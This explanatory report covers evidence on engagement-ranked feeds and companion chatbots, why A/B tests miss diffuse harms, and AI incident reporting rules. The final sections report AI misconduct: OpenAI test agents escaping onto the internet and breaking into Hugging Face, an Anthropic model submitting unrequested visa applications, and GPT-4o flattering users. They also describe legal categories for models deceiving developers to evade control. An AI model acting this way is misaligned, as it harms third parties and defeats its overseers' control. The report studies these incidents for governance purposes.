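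Under the test in the first section, a shift towards conservative positions does not count as a harm. The experiment matters here because of its method. If a company switches off its ranking for some users and finds no change, it could be wrong to conclude that the ranking never had an effect.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) may partly explain why the ranking promotes conservative posts to Democrats, who presumably don't want them. In the autumn of 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 American X users about 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and compared the answers with the values expressed in each person's two feeds. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values, but the posts that the ranking was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them.

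The researchers attribute this largely to replies. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts they objected to, and the ranking seemed to learn more from a reply than from a like. The mismatch was larger for Democrats. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in the feed.

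This study was observational, so it can't separate the effect of replies from other reasons why Democrats might see such posts. In an essay for Stuff, the researchers wrote that X's ranking was most likely to amplify posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe. Democrats might find more to object to in a feed like that even if they never replied. Gauthier and colleagues also found that the ranking increased the conservative share of political posts for Republicans and independents, though only from 52.4% to 54.2%, and angry replies are a less obvious explanation for that increase.

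### Changing what the ranking favours

Other researchers keep the ranking but change which posts it favors. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, then moved them up or down the feed. The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 campaign with 1,256 participants. Moving these posts down narrowed the thermometer gap by about 2.1 degrees.

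Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried something similar on a larger scale. They gave 9,386 people a browser extension that could alter their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. A control group of 2,729 kept the platforms' own ranking and the others got one of five alternatives:

- moving up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning;
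- doing the same, and also moving down insults and moral outrage;
- replacing political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans;
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value;
- adding news from 95 credible sources of varied political leanings.

Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD and narrowed the thermometer gap by about 1.5 degrees. Affective polarisation in the United States has been rising by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of that rise. Only two alternatives had a significant effect individually, the one that moved outrage down (0.042 SD) and the one that added news (0.044 SD). Part of the change came from people feeling less warm towards their own party.

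This small effect on polarisation is probably real. It passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, but polarisation was one of ten primary outcomes that Stray and colleagues had named in advance. If the alternatives had no effect and the ten outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would pass by luck is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. However, all five alternatives moved polarisation in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect on X.

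It is also almost the same size as a result that other researchers reported as no effect. As part of the 2020 project, economists led by Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram before the election. SIEPR reported the political findings under the title *Facebook went away. Political divides didn’t budge*. But Iyer gives the Facebook estimate as a fall in affective polarisation of 0.031 SD (p = 0.049). It was no longer significant once the economists adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. Some of the apparent conflict between these studies is therefore about how strictly to test a small effect, since their estimates are quite similar.

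The alternative feeds changed the time people spent on the platforms only slightly. Compared with the control group, people who saw them spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The extension worked only on computers, so the figures for phones could be larger. Users reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.038 SD), mainly with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

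None of this shows that the platforms' own ranking had made people more polarised. Adding good news sources might reduce polarisation even if the ordinary ranking had not increased it. To show that it had, researchers would have to compare the ordinary ranking with an unranked feed. Guess and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues both made that comparison and found no significant difference in polarisation. There is fairly good evidence that a ranking can change affective polarisation, but much weaker evidence that engagement-based ranking has raised it.

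### How much do these platforms affect mental health?

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the best experimental evidence on mood, which also comes from the economists' trial. The trial involved 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had been spending at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. Afterwards they asked everyone how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

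People who left Facebook for the full six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations (SD) better than the control group, a result that is very unlikely to be due to chance. People who left Instagram scored 0.041 SD better, but this was no longer significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes. The Facebook effect seemed larger in people over 35, and the Instagram effect seemed largest in women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 SD. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the group differences need confirming.

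Participants' expectations may have influenced the result, as Meta said they had in Project Mercury. Allcott and colleagues reduced this problem by asking the control group to deactivate for a week too, so that everyone saw themselves as part of a deactivation study, but they acknowledge that they can't rule it out. The extra $125 paid to the treatment group might also have improved some people's mood.

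Other features of the design could make the estimate too low. When people left Instagram, they spent all the time they saved on other phone apps. If those apps lower mood as much as Instagram does, the trial would find no benefit from leaving. Each participant also left while their friends stayed.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) studied whole communities in *Social Media and Mental Health*. Facebook opened to students at Harvard in February 2004 and then to other colleges in stages, before it admitted the general public in September 2006. The economists combined the dates for 775 colleges with a long-running survey of students' health, and used a method called *difference-in-differences*. For example, if an index of poor mental health rose by 0.10 standard deviations at a college that had just got Facebook, and by 0.02 over the same period at one that was still waiting, they would attribute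 the difference of 0.08 to Facebook, assuming that the two colleges would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by an estimated 0.085 standard deviations. That corresponds to about 27 students in every 100 with depression, up from 25, and is about 22% of the effect of losing a job on mental health. The effect grew with the length of exposure over the two and a half years studied. Students who felt they compared badly with their peers, such as those living off campus, seem to have suffered most, which suggests that social comparison was the cause.

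This is good evidence about social media but not about ranked feeds. As Allcott and colleagues point out, Facebook had no news feed while it was spreading through the colleges in 2004 and 2005. The students were browsing each other's profiles, so engagement-based ranking could not have caused the effect the study found.

The title of a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Is this a lot or a little?* (2025), sums up the dispute over the deactivation trial. There is a respectable case that the effect was small. Allcott and colleagues note that the average psychological intervention improves emotional state by 0.27 SD, more than four times as much as leaving Facebook did. The gap in mood between Republicans and Democrats in their sample was eight times as large as the effect of leaving Facebook. Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues detected any effect of a change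 in ranking on wellbeing, though Gauthier and colleagues' trial was too small to rule out an effect of 0.060 SD.

The argument for "a lot" is the tail calculation from the first section. If 100 million users all improved by 0.060 SD, and a problem worth treating begins 2 SD from their current average, about 305,000 fewer of them would be past that threshold. This assumes that people near the threshold improve as much as everyone else, and that how often people report feeling anxious in the past month is evidence about illness.

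The college study gives some support to the first assumption. The effect was strongest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at highest risk of mental illness, and in that group depression diagnoses and antidepressant use also rose. Both sides can therefore accept the same estimate. They disagree about whether to judge it by what one user would notice or by how many people it affects, and better experiments won't settle that.

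Experiments could settle what effect ranking has by itself, but deactivation trials, like Project Mercury, measure the effect of the whole product. Trials that changed only the ranking have so far found no effect on wellbeing, so most of the effect on mood measured in deactivation trials may come from other parts of the product.

### How late the evidence came

Researchers now largely agree that engagement-based ranking shows people more hostile or uncivil content than a chronological feed does, as randomised experiments on Twitter, Bluesky and Facebook have found. None of these experiments lasted longer than six months, and researchers do not agree on how years of using a ranked feed affect a person.

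| Change | Introduced | Experiment or survey | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook reaches US colleges | 2004–2006 | Student health surveys from the period | 2022 |
| Twitter's ranked feed | 2016 | 2023 | 2023–2026 |
| Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 (attitudes), 2025 (mood) |

Some of the delay was avoidable. The data on students' mental health already existed when Facebook was spreading through colleges, but nobody published this comparison for 16 years. Outside researchers also needed either a company's cooperation or a way around it, such as a browser extension. Access has since become harder in some respects. Bagchi and colleagues used a Facebook dataset and noted in 2024 that the company had not updated it since 2022.

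The result from X is another reason to measure early. Once nearly everyone has used a ranked feed, researchers have few people left on whom to test switching it on, and those few have usually opted out for their own reasons. The comparison is easiest to make at launch, because a company can introduce a new ranking in some places before others, much as Facebook did with the colleges.

A study may also be published after the feed it describes has changed. Epstein and colleagues collected their data in the autumn of 2024 and published in August 2026. Bier replied that X had changed the ranking a month earlier, giving predicted replies 15 times more weight when the post came from a friend, and that this had cut ragebait by "[an] order of magnitude". Outsiders would have to collect the feeds again to check that claim.

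## Why can product tests look clean while a society is harmed?

Outsiders struggle to experiment on a feed, but the company that owns it does so all the time. In an *A/B test*, the company makes a change for a random share of users, leaves everyone else with the old version, and compares the two groups. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from online platforms and universities agreed about such tests at a workshop. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 tests a year, and some run over 100,000.

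A company could truthfully say that it tested every change to its ranking and found no harm. Such tests provide strong evidence about the outcomes they measure, among the people in them, while they run. They can still miss a diffuse harm, even if everyone involved is honest and competent.

### Effects too small for the sample

Two random groups always differ a little by chance, and a test has to distinguish a real effect from that. The *power* of a test is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there. Each group then needs roughly

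n = 15.7 / d²

people, where d is the size of the effect in SD. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 is the cutoff for 5% significance, the 0.84 provides the 80% power, and the 2 is there because both groups' averages are uncertain. An effect of 0.1 SD needs about 1,570 people per group. The feed's effect on mood, 0.03 SD, needs about 17,400.

Product tests can detect very small effects on clicks. If a company with 100 million users puts 1% of them in each group, each group has a million people, and the test can detect an effect of 0.004 standard deviations (SD). The company logs clicks automatically, but it has to ask people about their mood. If 1,570 people in each group answer the questionnaire, the test has only a 13% chance of detecting a shift of 0.03 SD. The rest of the time, the analyst reports "no significant effect", which a manager can easily read as "no effect".

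A harm is much harder to detect when it builds up in steps. Suppose the 0.03 SD comes from 50 changes to the ranking, each adding 0.0006 SD. To test one change, about 43.6 million people per group, or 87% of the feed's users, would have to fill in questionnaires. Every change could pass its test, much as each extension of the Alaska jackscrew's lubrication interval looked harmless.

Analysts can reduce the number of people these tests need by asking the same people before the test starts and subtracting the part of each later answer that the earlier one predicts. This method, known in the industry as CUPED, reduces the variance by the square of the correlation between the two answers (*Zero to Hero*, 2021). With a correlation of 0.7, the variance falls by 49%, so the 17,400 people become about 8,900. Detecting a change of 0.0006 SD would still require 22 million people.

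Outside researchers have far smaller samples. Without adjustment, Stray and colleagues could reliably detect only effects above about 0.064 SD, even when they compared their control group with all the alternative feeds combined. They found no effect on wellbeing, but they could have missed a shift of 0.03 SD.

### When the control group changes too

A/B tests also assume that a change given to some users doesn't affect the others. When it does, researchers call this *interference*. Suppose a new ranking adds 0.1 points to a user's score on the low-mood questionnaire through the posts they see. It also raises the score indirectly, by making other people more hostile or anxious. This indirect effect is proportional to the share of users who have the new ranking, and reaches 2 points when everyone has it.

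| Share of users with the new ranking | Rise for those who have it | Rise for those who don't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 2.1 | nobody left | no comparison |

The test detects 0.1 points of harm out of an eventual 2.1, or less than 5%. Testing on half the users doesn't help, because the indirect harm reaches both groups equally and disappears when the analyst subtracts one group's result from the other's.

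*Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Trencséni, 2026) simulates product tests on networks of up to a billion users, where people post more when their friends post more. If each extra post prompts half a post from others, which prompts a quarter, and so on, one extra post eventually becomes two, and the test detects about half of that total. If each extra post prompts nine tenths of another, the test detects about a tenth of the total. Running the test longer doesn't close the gap. The model assumes that people influence each other, so its results don't show how strongly they do so on a real platform.

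In *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, Min, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a change to Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, in two ways at once. The change was meant to get people to share more videos. In the ordinary test, which assigned users one by one, it increased sharing by 7.8%. The other test assigned whole clusters of connected users, so that most people who received a video from someone in the test had the same version as the sender. There, the increase was 26.6%, so the ordinary test had found less than a third of the effect. Kuaishou wanted this effect, but a harm that spread in the same way would be just as easy to underestimate.

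Changing what publishers write is probably the most important way a feed causes harm that product tests miss. If only 1% of readers get a ranking that rewards outrage, a newspaper has no reason to change what it writes and may not notice the ranking, but it has a strong reason to change after a full launch. For the same reason, Facebook's early tests of its "meaningful social interactions" ranking on a subset of users could not have revealed that political parties would post more attacks. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but "you use what works". The parties' posts then reached everyone, so a control group that kept the old ranking would have seen them too.

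*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) gives two reasons why A/B tests rarely capture how producers respond to an algorithm. A company can't easily sort producers into separate groups, and producers take time to adapt. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe a likely example from the games platform Roblox. Tests of a new thumbnail format found no significant effect, but the company's measures improved after launch, perhaps because creators had redesigned their thumbnails to suit the format. Something else may have caused the improvement, and there was no comparison group to rule that out because everyone had the new format.

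### Effects that take years

Most tests end long before a habit or an institution could change. Sigerson and colleagues say tests typically last three days to three months, and cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most tests lasted two weeks or less.

One remedy is a *long-term holdout*, a random group of users who go without a change for months or years after everyone else gets it. Facebook ran a version of this in which a random group's ranking had fewer "quality" terms, which push down clickbait and pages that exist mainly to carry adverts. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. A one-month test would have favoured the worse ranking, even by the company's own standard.

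The experts at the workshop thought such reversals were rare. At Netflix, a decision based on two weeks of data would have matched one based on two months in 95% of 200 tests, and Microsoft could not find an experiment in which a significant effect had changed direction. These results are reassuring about viewing time and subscriptions, but they all concern business outcomes, and two months is still short. The experts also said that reversals are more common in some areas, including changes to content quality, which matter most for a feed. They acknowledged that systematic evidence is scarce.

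Holdouts cost money, because engineers have to maintain an old version and some users miss improvements. They also don't solve interference. People in the holdout read the same newspapers and argue with the same relatives as everyone else, so in the example above, their mood would still differ from other users' by only 0.1 points after two years.

Companies more often use a *surrogate*, a short-term stand-in for the outcome they care about. An analyst might find in old records that people who comment more in one week are more likely to be using the app six months later. If a new ranking increases comments, the analyst predicts it will also increase long-term use.

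*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions needed to predict a long-term outcome from a short-term stand-in. *Surrogacy* means that the product change affects the long-term outcome only through the stand-in. *Comparability* means that the relationship between the stand-in and the outcome in the old data still holds in the new experiment. A ranking that gets more comments by starting quarrels could violate both. The quarrels may drive people away regardless of how much they comment, and a week of angry comments may not predict loyalty the way a week of friendly ones did.

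Pandora, a music service, ran a 21-month test of how many adverts listeners would tolerate. Effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. Several standard ways of predicting the long-term effect from ordinary usage records gave biased answers, and some got the direction of the effect wrong. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a short-term stand-in for a long-term outcome requires at least some long experiments. A stand-in for mood would need long experiments that measured mood, and none of their examples measured it.

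### Losses that retention doesn't show

Even a perfect estimate of long-term use would fail to identify people who are worse off but keep using the product. Retention shows that users prefer having the product to giving it up while others keep it, but not whether they would rather nobody had it.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, separated these two preferences in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked what payment the students would want for deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students knew that the researchers might later draw a random amount and hold them to their answer, so it paid to be honest. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these averages for people who used the platform:

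| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves and others stay | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student leaves and the researchers ask others on campus to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants on campus leave, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit TikTok alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. Taken at face value, this means being the one student without TikTok is about $79 worse than nobody having it. This is a *collective trap*, in which people use a product because others do, though they would prefer that it did not exist. The most common reason users in this trap gave for staying was fear of missing out. For comparison, only 5% of students would have preferred a world without a maps app.

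Users caught in this trap look loyal in the company's data. The data leaves out people who don't use the product, yet 83% of the students who did not use TikTok would have paid something for a campus without it. Deactivation trials also miss this harm, because each participant leaves while their friends stay.

The measured size of the trap depends on how researchers ask about it. Judging by what they would pay, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, 46% put a negative value on it and 57% said they would prefer a world without it. The participants were students, who are an unusual group, and the experiment tested whole platforms, so it can't show that the ranking causes the trap.

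Tests can also miss people who have stopped using a product. Sigerson and colleagues note that short experiments include too many very active people and may miss anyone who doesn't open the app during the test. If a feed has already driven somebody away, the next test of that feed will not count them. Tests of other products can mislead too. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, described in a later section, did well in A/B tests before the company withdrew it for flattering users.

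### A ranking that learns from its users

The ranking keeps learning from what people click, although we have so far treated it as a fixed product that a company switches on or off. This learning can change what everyone sees without changing anyone's opinions.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a simple model of this loop, which they first released in October 2025. It contains ten news articles about one event, from outlets ranging from the extreme left to the extreme right. Users arrive one after another, and each goes through the same steps:

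1. The user clicks one article. Articles nearer the top and articles from the user's own side have a better chance.
2. The user may then like or share it.
3. A click adds 1 to the article's popularity, and a like or share adds a bonus, η.
4. In a personalised ranking, this counts for less in the lists shown to people with other politics. The reduction is λ, so at λ = 1 the left, centre and right each have a list of their own.
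5. The software sorts the articles by popularity, and the next user sees the new order.

Realistic numbers came from an experiment in which 432 Americans chose articles from a ranked list that did not update. Each step up the list made an article about 9% more likely to get a click. People chose articles from their own position about one and a half to two times as often as chance would predict. People at the extremes liked or shared about half of what they clicked, compared with 30–40% for moderates and centrists.

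Next, 1,534 people used rankings that did update. One version showed everyone the same list and counted only clicks (λ = 0, η = 0). The other had separate lists by political leaning and added a bonus of 100 for a like or share (λ = 1, η = 100). In that version, people on both left and right clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, mostly at the expense of centrist news. Extreme-right articles averaged position 7.7 in the shared list and 3.2 in the list for right-leaning users. Each person used a given list only once, but more extreme users had moved their favourites up, and more moderate users then clicked what was near the top.

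The experiment shows that the loop can work with real people, but not how strong it is on a platform. Each version had only three separate rankings per topic, too few for a significant result when each ranking counts as a single observation. A bonus of 100 is also much larger than Facebook's weighting, which gave a comment 30 points and a like 1. And the researchers measured clicks, which don't necessarily change what people believe.

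An A/B test can miss a feedback loop because the same software usually learns from both groups. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a test that showed recent posts to one group more often. The shared system used what it learned about recent posts from that group's clicks for the control group too.

What a recommender system learns from a change can also keep affecting users after the change ends. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that wanted people to stop watching and go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform showed a random group of users videos of celebrities telling them to sleep. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75%, and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers think the system learned from the responses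 that these users liked celebrities, and began showing them more celebrity videos. Random assignment is good evidence that the campaign caused the rise, but the evidence for their explanation is indirect and comes from the platform's logs. They found the rise because they tracked total use for two months, and not just whether people watched the reminders.

### Better designs and their costs

Since friends influence each other, a company can assign groups of friends to the same version of a product, as Kuaishou did. This is called *cluster randomisation*, and it is less accurate when more friendships cross between clusters. In Trencséni's model, if people pass on half of every effect, the test measures about 91% of the effect of a full launch when 90% of friendships fall inside clusters, and about 65% when 45% do.

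Clusters make the sample less informative because people in the same cluster resemble each other. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of people surveyed per cluster and r is the correlation between their answers. Kuaishou's clusters had 5,045 users on average. Even if r were only 0.001, surveying everyone in them would require six times as many people as a survey without clusters. Surveying 50 people in each of many clusters would require only 5% more, so the increase is manageable for a questionnaire.

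But a national newspaper reaches people in many clusters of friends. One answer is to separate creators as well as viewers into groups, so that each group of viewers sees only its own creators. This isolation can itself change the outcome that such experiments are meant to measure. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured its effect at Snap when both groups had the same ranking. Reducing the creators available to viewers from 70% to 10% cut the time they spent on new, unfamiliar content by 12.3%. In the smallest group, with 2% of creators, the cut was 29.8%. The effect on the feed as a whole was about a tenth as large.

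The other answer is to randomise whole countries or regions, so that publishers in the treated ones have a reason to adapt. This leaves few units to compare, and each has its own elections and recessions, which add noise. Suppose a company gives a new ranking to ten countries and withholds it from ten others, and that average mood in each country ordinarily varies by 0.05 SD a year. The test could reliably detect an effect of about 0.06 SD but would miss one of 0.03 SD. It would easily detect the 2.1 points in the earlier example, which are 0.21 SD. An ordinary test would measure only 0.01 SD of that effect, about a twentieth, so the country-level test can be more useful even though it is less precise.

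Companies already launch many changes in stages, and a *staggered launch* can provide evidence with little extra effort. Zheng and Zhao recommend including a stage at 50% and checking whether the difference between the groups grows, which can reveal some kinds of adaptation. Trencséni notes that if the difference shrinks, the change may be spreading to the control group. A steady difference proves little, though, since in the earlier example it is 0.1 points at every stage.

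The analyst should also compare the average of all users between stages. In the example, that average rises by 0.21 points when 10% of users have the new ranking and by 1.89 when 90% do. Dividing the difference, 1.68, by the 0.8 increase in coverage gives the full 2.1. The estimate is accurate only if each stage lasts until people and publishers have adapted and nothing else changes. If a recession added 0.5 points between the two stages, the estimate would be about 2.7.

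Launching country by country in random order protects against this, because a worldwide recession would affect both the countries that have the ranking and those still waiting for it. But the launch takes longer, and a rival that launches everywhere at once may win users in the meantime. The comparison also ends once every country has the ranking. If that happens after two years, the experiment can't detect a harm that takes five years to appear, because no country without the ranking is left to compare against.

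## Can incident reports reveal a harm that has no single incident?

Staff and the public can report problems that nobody thought to look for, while a product test covers only the outcomes that somebody chose to measure. The best-known reporting system of this kind is in aviation and has run for half a century.

### Near misses in the air

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn other airlines. About six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

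The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting near misses the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew describes what happened. If the reporter broke a rule by mistake and files within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty. Accidents and crimes get no such protection.
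2. Analysts with experience of flying or air traffic control read the report, and may telephone the reporter to ask about anything the form left out.
3. Once the analysts have finished, NASA removes names and other identifying details.
4. NASA alerts whoever can remove the hazard, publishes lessons in a monthly newsletter and adds anonymised reports to a public database.

Other industries have tended to copy the form of incident reporting but neglect the analysis and follow-up. In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), Carl Macrae, who also analysed the Uber crash, argued that hospitals often mistook collecting many reports for learning, when the learning comes from investigating a few of them well and changing something afterwards. The number of reports also doesn't show how common a problem is, because it depends partly on how many people bother to report it.

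Even a well-run reporting system needs someone to notice something. A pilot who narrowly misses a mountain knows it. But suppose a company runs a companion chatbot, a program that people talk to as they would to a friend, with 10 million users. A year of use raises each user's score on a loneliness questionnaire by 0.03 SD. By the same calculation as for the feed, this moves about 16,700 more users past a threshold 2 SD above the mean. Yet no conversation went wrong, and a user whose score has risen by three tenths of a point has no incident to report.

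### What gets into the public collections

AI has no equivalent of NASA's system, but several organisations collect incidents from public sources. The AI Incident Database indexes "harms or near harms", and its entry numbers had reached 1,697 by September 2026. Members of the public and experts submit reports, many of them news stories, and each entry describes an event. In one recent entry, an AI system for taking medical notes falsely recorded that an Australian patient used psychedelic mushrooms.

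The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches news articles for AI incidents. Its definition of an incident covers an "event, circumstance or series of events", so a slow harm could qualify. But the monitor will find the chatbot's effect on loneliness only after a journalist has written about it, probably after a researcher has discovered it.

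A third project rates incidents that others have collected. MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to score each incident in the AI Incident Database on 13 types of harm, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". The researchers say the model's scores match the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' scores match each other. They added psychological harm and epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) to an older list of ten types, so the tracker has categories that would suit harms from a feed or a chatbot.

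The model rates one incident at a time. According to the tracker's own description, the scale "does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events", such as the loss of jobs. If somebody did enter the chatbot's effect on a single user, the right rating would be "Negligible". Ten million such entries would all still be rated "Negligible", because the scale has no step for adding them up.

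The collections also depend on who submits what, and when. Of the five latest entries displayed in the AI Incident Database in September 2026, two concerned police officers who had used licence-plate readers to track women, and one of those stories dated from October 2022. Someone counting new entries by month might see a sudden rise in police stalking when a contributor had perhaps just searched for old cases. The MIT researchers warn that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable and that people should treat trends in the data as indicative.

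Incident collections are still useful because they show what kinds of failure have already occurred, and a run of similar entries can justify an investigation. But they hold the cases that a journalist or volunteer found striking, so they are unlikely to include a slight increase in loneliness.

### What companies have to report

The law could fill this gap by requiring companies to report what outsiders cannot see. So far, legislators have written these requirements mostly for sudden and severe events.

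| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to 2027–2028 | A death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
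| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | In force | The same | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours |
| US federal practices | Voluntary | An AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls | None that binds |

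The European Union's AI Act calls a reportable event a *serious incident*. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide. The AI Act sets the two- and ten-day reporting deadlines in the table, and AI CERTs, a certification company, summarises the European Commission's 2025 draft guidance on them. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

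The companion chatbot probably isn't a high-risk system, since the Act's list covers uses such as hiring, education and policing. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for systems built on the same provider's general-purpose model, so the Office would supervise the chatbot if the company also developed the model behind it. That changes who would receive a report, but the company still has to report only serious incidents.

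Three tenths of a point is not serious harm to anyone's health. Some of the 16,700 extra people past the threshold may be seriously unwell, but about 93% of the users past it would have been past it anyway, so the company could deny a likely link in any one case. The Act covers harm that a system causes "directly or indirectly", and a lawyer might argue that good evidence about the whole group is enough, but the company would first need to have done the study that produced it.

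California's SB 53 applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power, so it would not cover a small company that licenses somebody else's model for its chatbot. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the law defines four categories of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. These range from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Such a catastrophe must also arise from "a single incident", which excludes harm that a chatbot causes gradually.

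The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade control, but the chatbot deceives nobody. Members of the public can also report incidents to California, but only incidents of the same kinds, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition. A shorter deadline in those states therefore makes no difference in the chatbot's case.

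Another Californian law, SB 243, does cover companion chatbots. As signed in October 2025, it requires operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. This is a rare legal requirement to report a total instead of an event. The state would still learn little about loneliness from these totals, since most lonely people are not in crisis, and the totals will also change whenever a company adjusts the software that triggers referrals.

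No federal law clearly requires companies to report when their AI systems break out of a test. At the end of September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a safety accord that Trump called "morally binding". His new Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, then told companies to report rogue behaviour at once. It did so after an Anthropic model that was meant to fill in a practice form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, as Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

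On 15 October the task force formally began 120 days of work and assigned the defence official Emil Michael to build a reporting system. It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In early December six companies agreed on dates for hiring auditors and setting internal controls, but none of the five deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) concerns incident reports.

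The definition in the table comes from NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from the US standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies. Under this definition, an incident requires the AI system to do something it was not told to do. The chatbot was built to keep people talking, so it doesn't meet the definition when it does that. The agencies also want reports of near misses, but a near miss is an event that almost became one of these incidents, so the chatbot's behavior doesn't count as a near miss either.

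### When even a break-in falls below the threshold

Even a harm with a date, a victim and a known cause can fall outside these rules. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

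Since nobody was hurt, only the category for deception could have applied. Arnold and Llerena divide it into separate tests. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer, outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They think the agents might have met any one of these tests, but find it far less clear that the agents met all of them.

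OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta say it remains unclear whether the company had to report the breach, because it arguably caused none of the listed harms.

Arnold and Llerena object that often nobody can tell whether an event shows increased risk until somebody has gathered the facts, which is the purpose of incident reporting. The objection is stronger for the chatbot, because lonely users don't know that there is anything to investigate, whereas Hugging Face at least knew after the breach that somebody had attacked it.

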